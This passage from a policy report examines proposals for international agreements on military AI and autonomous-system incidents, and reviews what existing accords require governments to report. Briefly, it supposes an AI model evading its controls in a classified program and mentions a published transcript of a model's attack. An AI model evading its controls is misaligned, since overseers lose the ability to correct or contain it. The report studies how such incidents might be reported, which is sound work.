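Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces, mainly in the air and at sea. Governments could also tell each other when they were sending such systems into disputed areas, and their armed forces would have a way to ask questions afterwards. They suggested that this might include a hotline for use during an incident.

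They count the proposal among confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. These can be informal and do not usually limit how many weapons a country has. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has reported broad agreement among officials, academics and companies that such measures are useful while treaties are hard to conclude.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that autonomous systems need their own rules because they cannot interpret a vague order as a person can. A human captain understands an instruction to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous boat follows its programming even when the situation has changed and no commander would want it to. The boat's owners may not have foreseen what it would do, and the other side can only guess whether anyone intended it.

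Navies have faced a similar problem. From the 12th century, European states developed prize law to govern which ships a captain could attack at sea, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to captured crews. Captains were out of contact with their governments for long periods, so the rules had to work without instructions from home.

An uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea might turn sharply towards a Chinese frigate because its software has misread the frigate's wake. Without an agreement, the Chinese captain would have perhaps a minute to decide whether this was an attack, a provocation or a fault. With an agreement, the captain would already know that uncrewed boats were in the area and what distance they were meant to keep. An American officer could call to say the boat was malfunctioning and its operators were shutting it down. At the next review, the Chinese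 navy could ask why it had happened and whether it would happen again.

The call would reveal only that the Americans did not intend the turn, since the Chinese crew can already see the boat's course and speed. The officer would not need to explain what the sensor had misread. This is the proposal's main strength, because a rival can already see much of what makes an AI incident dangerous to it, and much of what is secret is inside the software. Horowitz and Scharre make a related point about compliance. Anyone nearby can see whether an autonomous boat keeps its distance, even though no foreign inspector can read its code.

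In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI. He too pointed to the 1972 agreement.

#### False excuses and real faults

The hardest objection is that software makes it easy to lie about accidents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concedes that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident. When a ship's rudder jams, the rudder itself is physical evidence. But a government that sent a drone boat to test a rival's reactions could blame the software afterwards, giving the same explanation as a government whose software had failed.

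The government could offer proof, such as the boat's logs or a demonstration of the fault, but the most convincing evidence is also what it would least want a rival to have. Anthropic could publish a transcript of its model's attack, but a navy is unlikely to share similar records with the government that owns the frigate.

An agreement can reduce the problem by not accepting a malfunction as an excuse for a violation. If reporting a malfunction cancelled the complaint, governments would report a lot of them. Under rules based on behaviour, a boat that comes too close has broken the rule whatever the reason, and the malfunction notice only helps the other captain stay calm in the meantime. A country that reported five such faults in a year would have to explain at the review why it was still sending the boats out. It would also be revealing to its rival that its equipment was unreliable,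 which militaries are reluctant to do.

Sharing information about failures could also help a rival build better weapons. Horowitz thinks the United States will be especially cautious about this with China. He suggests starting with measures that make AI safer without making it more capable, much as permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, prevent unauthorised use without making the weapons more powerful. He admits that nobody yet knows how this would work technically. According to the 2021 paper, a government has to decide whether it would rather face an enemy whose AI works well or one whose AI is prone to accidents.

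#### Checking and keeping the rules

Verification is a problem mainly for the advance notices. An observer can't tell how autonomous a boat is by looking at its hull, and an operator may be able to change its level of autonomy with a switch. Horowitz and Scharre considered marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. They noted that operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own equipment, so a foreign crew could easily misread a marking. They also noted that a signal people trust but misunderstand may be worse than no signal.

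Governments may also stop following the rules when it suits them. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to obey prize law, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the United States and China already had two agreements on military encounters, from 1998 and 2014, and that incidents between their ships and aircraft continued.

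An agreement can be useful without preventing every incident. It would be worth having if one telephone call led a frigate captain to hold fire. But that depends on someone answering the call, and Horowitz and Scharre recognise that such contacts are most difficult when they are most needed.

The proposal also covers only machines that encounter a rival's forces. A rival could not complain at a yearly meeting about bad data in a targeting system, because it would not know about the problem.

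#### The idea since 2021

Researchers have tried to make the proposal more concrete. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. The project held a workshop with AI companies, officials, military officers and academics. The field was so small that one participant, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, guessed people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. In March 2024, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* applied the approach to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where American and Chinese forces are most likely to meet.

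Horowitz's 2026 version is more modest than the original and no longer mentions a hotline. He describes a forum in which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially those deployed in the field, and suggests adding it to the existing talks between the United States and China on maritime incidents. The two governments reached no such agreement while he worked on emerging weapons at the Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, and neither appears to have formally proposed one since.

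Chinese analysts at Fudan University described the same gap in June 2026. They wrote that military AI lacks stable channels for notifying others of incidents, and that each country can see little of how its competitors use AI or how closely people supervise it. They fear that AI could make officers quicker to read a local clash as a strategic signal. Much of their paper criticises American policy, but this part is close to Horowitz's argument.

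### What current agreements require

Governments have signed or negotiated several texts on military or advanced AI since 2023, but none clearly requires one government to tell another about a military AI incident.

| Text | Who has joined | Closest wording to a duty to report | Are secret programs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Sixty countries, including the United States but not China or Russia | Safeguards to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Yes in principle, but nobody outside checks |
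| REAIM summit text, February 2026 | 35 countries, without the United States or China | No apparent commitment to notify | Not separately |
| US–China understanding, November 2024 | The United States and China | None; it concerns human control of nuclear weapons | Nuclear forces only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | The 128 members of a weapons convention | "Effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting, in a 2025 draft | Yes, if the weapon meets the definition |
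| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | "Timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" | Not mentioned |

#### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, is the broadest of these texts on military AI. Its signatories promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these promises requires a government to tell anyone that a system has failed. The promises are not legally binding, and the declaration makes no exception for classified programs.

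The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed the Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed that summit's text. The Seoul text encouraged governments in general terms to build confidence and exchange lessons, but none of the three summits' texts appears to commit a country to reporting a particular incident.

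#### The United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to resume talks between their armed forces and to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. A year later they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement concerns how each side designs its own command system, so it does not require either to report anything.

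In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the two countries had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems as they arose. An officer could use such a channel to explain that a drone had malfunctioned, but there is no public sign that the two sides have agreed to use them this way, or that the channels have any rules on AI.

#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva in November 2026 and told a group of government experts to write an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of document it would be. The experts will meet for 10 days a year and report in 2028, when they are due to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The fullest account of the meeting is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず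 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The wording is a compromise. The United States had asked for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, because countries could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted a year of negotiations on a binding protocol. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. But the experts work by consensus, so one country can block any rule, including a rule on reporting.

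The experts already had a draft provision on incidents to build on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that states "must ensure" they have internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents in which the use of a lethal autonomous weapon may have broken the laws of war. The experts kept revising the text until September, so the final wording may differ. They adopted their report on three years of work on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the November conference endorsed its contents.

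Even as drafted, this provision would cover few of the incidents in earlier sections, and the reports would stay inside the government that had the accident. It would apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which rules out Maven, because people approved the targets it recommended. The incident would also have to raise a possible breach of the laws of war. The shootdown of the Tornado was a mistake by one ally against another, but it was not obviously a violation, so a similar accident with an autonomous weapon might not count.

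The draft encourages countries to voluntarily share how they review new weapons for legality, taking into account national security and companies' secrets. Some governments were anxious to avoid committing even to that. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said it could accept the September report only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the November decision a missed opportunity. The committee wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict. Such a ban would probably reduce accidents more than a reporting rule would, but it would also need a way to find out when a weapon had behaved unpredictably.

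#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the only one of these texts that directly mentions sharing incidents across borders. Its signatories are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They describe rapid alerts as essential to stop risks from spreading. Information could pass between governments, between companies, or between governments and companies. It would include "precursor signals of serious harm", which seems to describe near misses.

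The promise is weaker in its details. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline, do not define a serious incident and name nobody to receive an alert. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

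The list of signatories was still changing after the ceremony on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither list includes the United States or China.

The Call is about frontier models in general. It does not mention military or classified programs, so it neither expressly covers nor exempts them. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both supply American classified networks, have signed it. If OpenAI learned from a cleared employee that its model had evaded its controls in a secret American program, the Call would encourage the company to alert other governments, but American law would forbid it, and the company would obey the law. OpenAI could still warn others if it reproduced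 the fault in its civilian model, provided the warning revealed nothing about the secret program. Encouraging such warnings may be the most useful thing the Call can do for military AI.

### Older agreements that could cover an AI incident

Some older military agreements, though not written with AI in mind, come closer to requiring notice. They apply to what a ship, aircraft or network does, whatever the cause.

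Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, for example, if an autonomous American boat operating as a naval vessel collided with a Russian warship, the United States would find it hard to avoid the duty to exchange information merely because no one was steering. The two governments could dispute whether an uncrewed boat counts as a ship under the agreement, and the yearly review would be a sensible place to settle the question.

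In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to prevent certain dangerous military activities in peacetime. According to Russia Matters, these include unintentionally entering the other side's territory and interfering with command and control networks in ways that could injure its personnel or damage its equipment. A drone that strayed over a border because of a software fault would fit the description of unintentional entry well. An AI agent that disrupted a Russian command network might count as interference, though the agreement covers forces operating close to each other and was probably meant to address jamming.

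The Vienna Document of 2011, a set of military confidence-building measures for Europe, provides for governments to consult each other about unusual military activities and hazardous incidents. It is broader than the 1971 agreement and could cover an autonomous vehicle that fired by mistake near a border. But relations between Russia and the West have since broken down, and the document does not cover the Pacific.

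China has joined fewer of these agreements. In 2014 it joined the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, along with the United States, Russia and 18 other countries. Under the code, naval ships and aircraft should keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks. The code is not binding and does not apply to coastguards, although Chinese coastguard ships are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea. The governments could extend it to uncrewed vessels by adding a few paragraphs, without first agreeing on what counts as AI.
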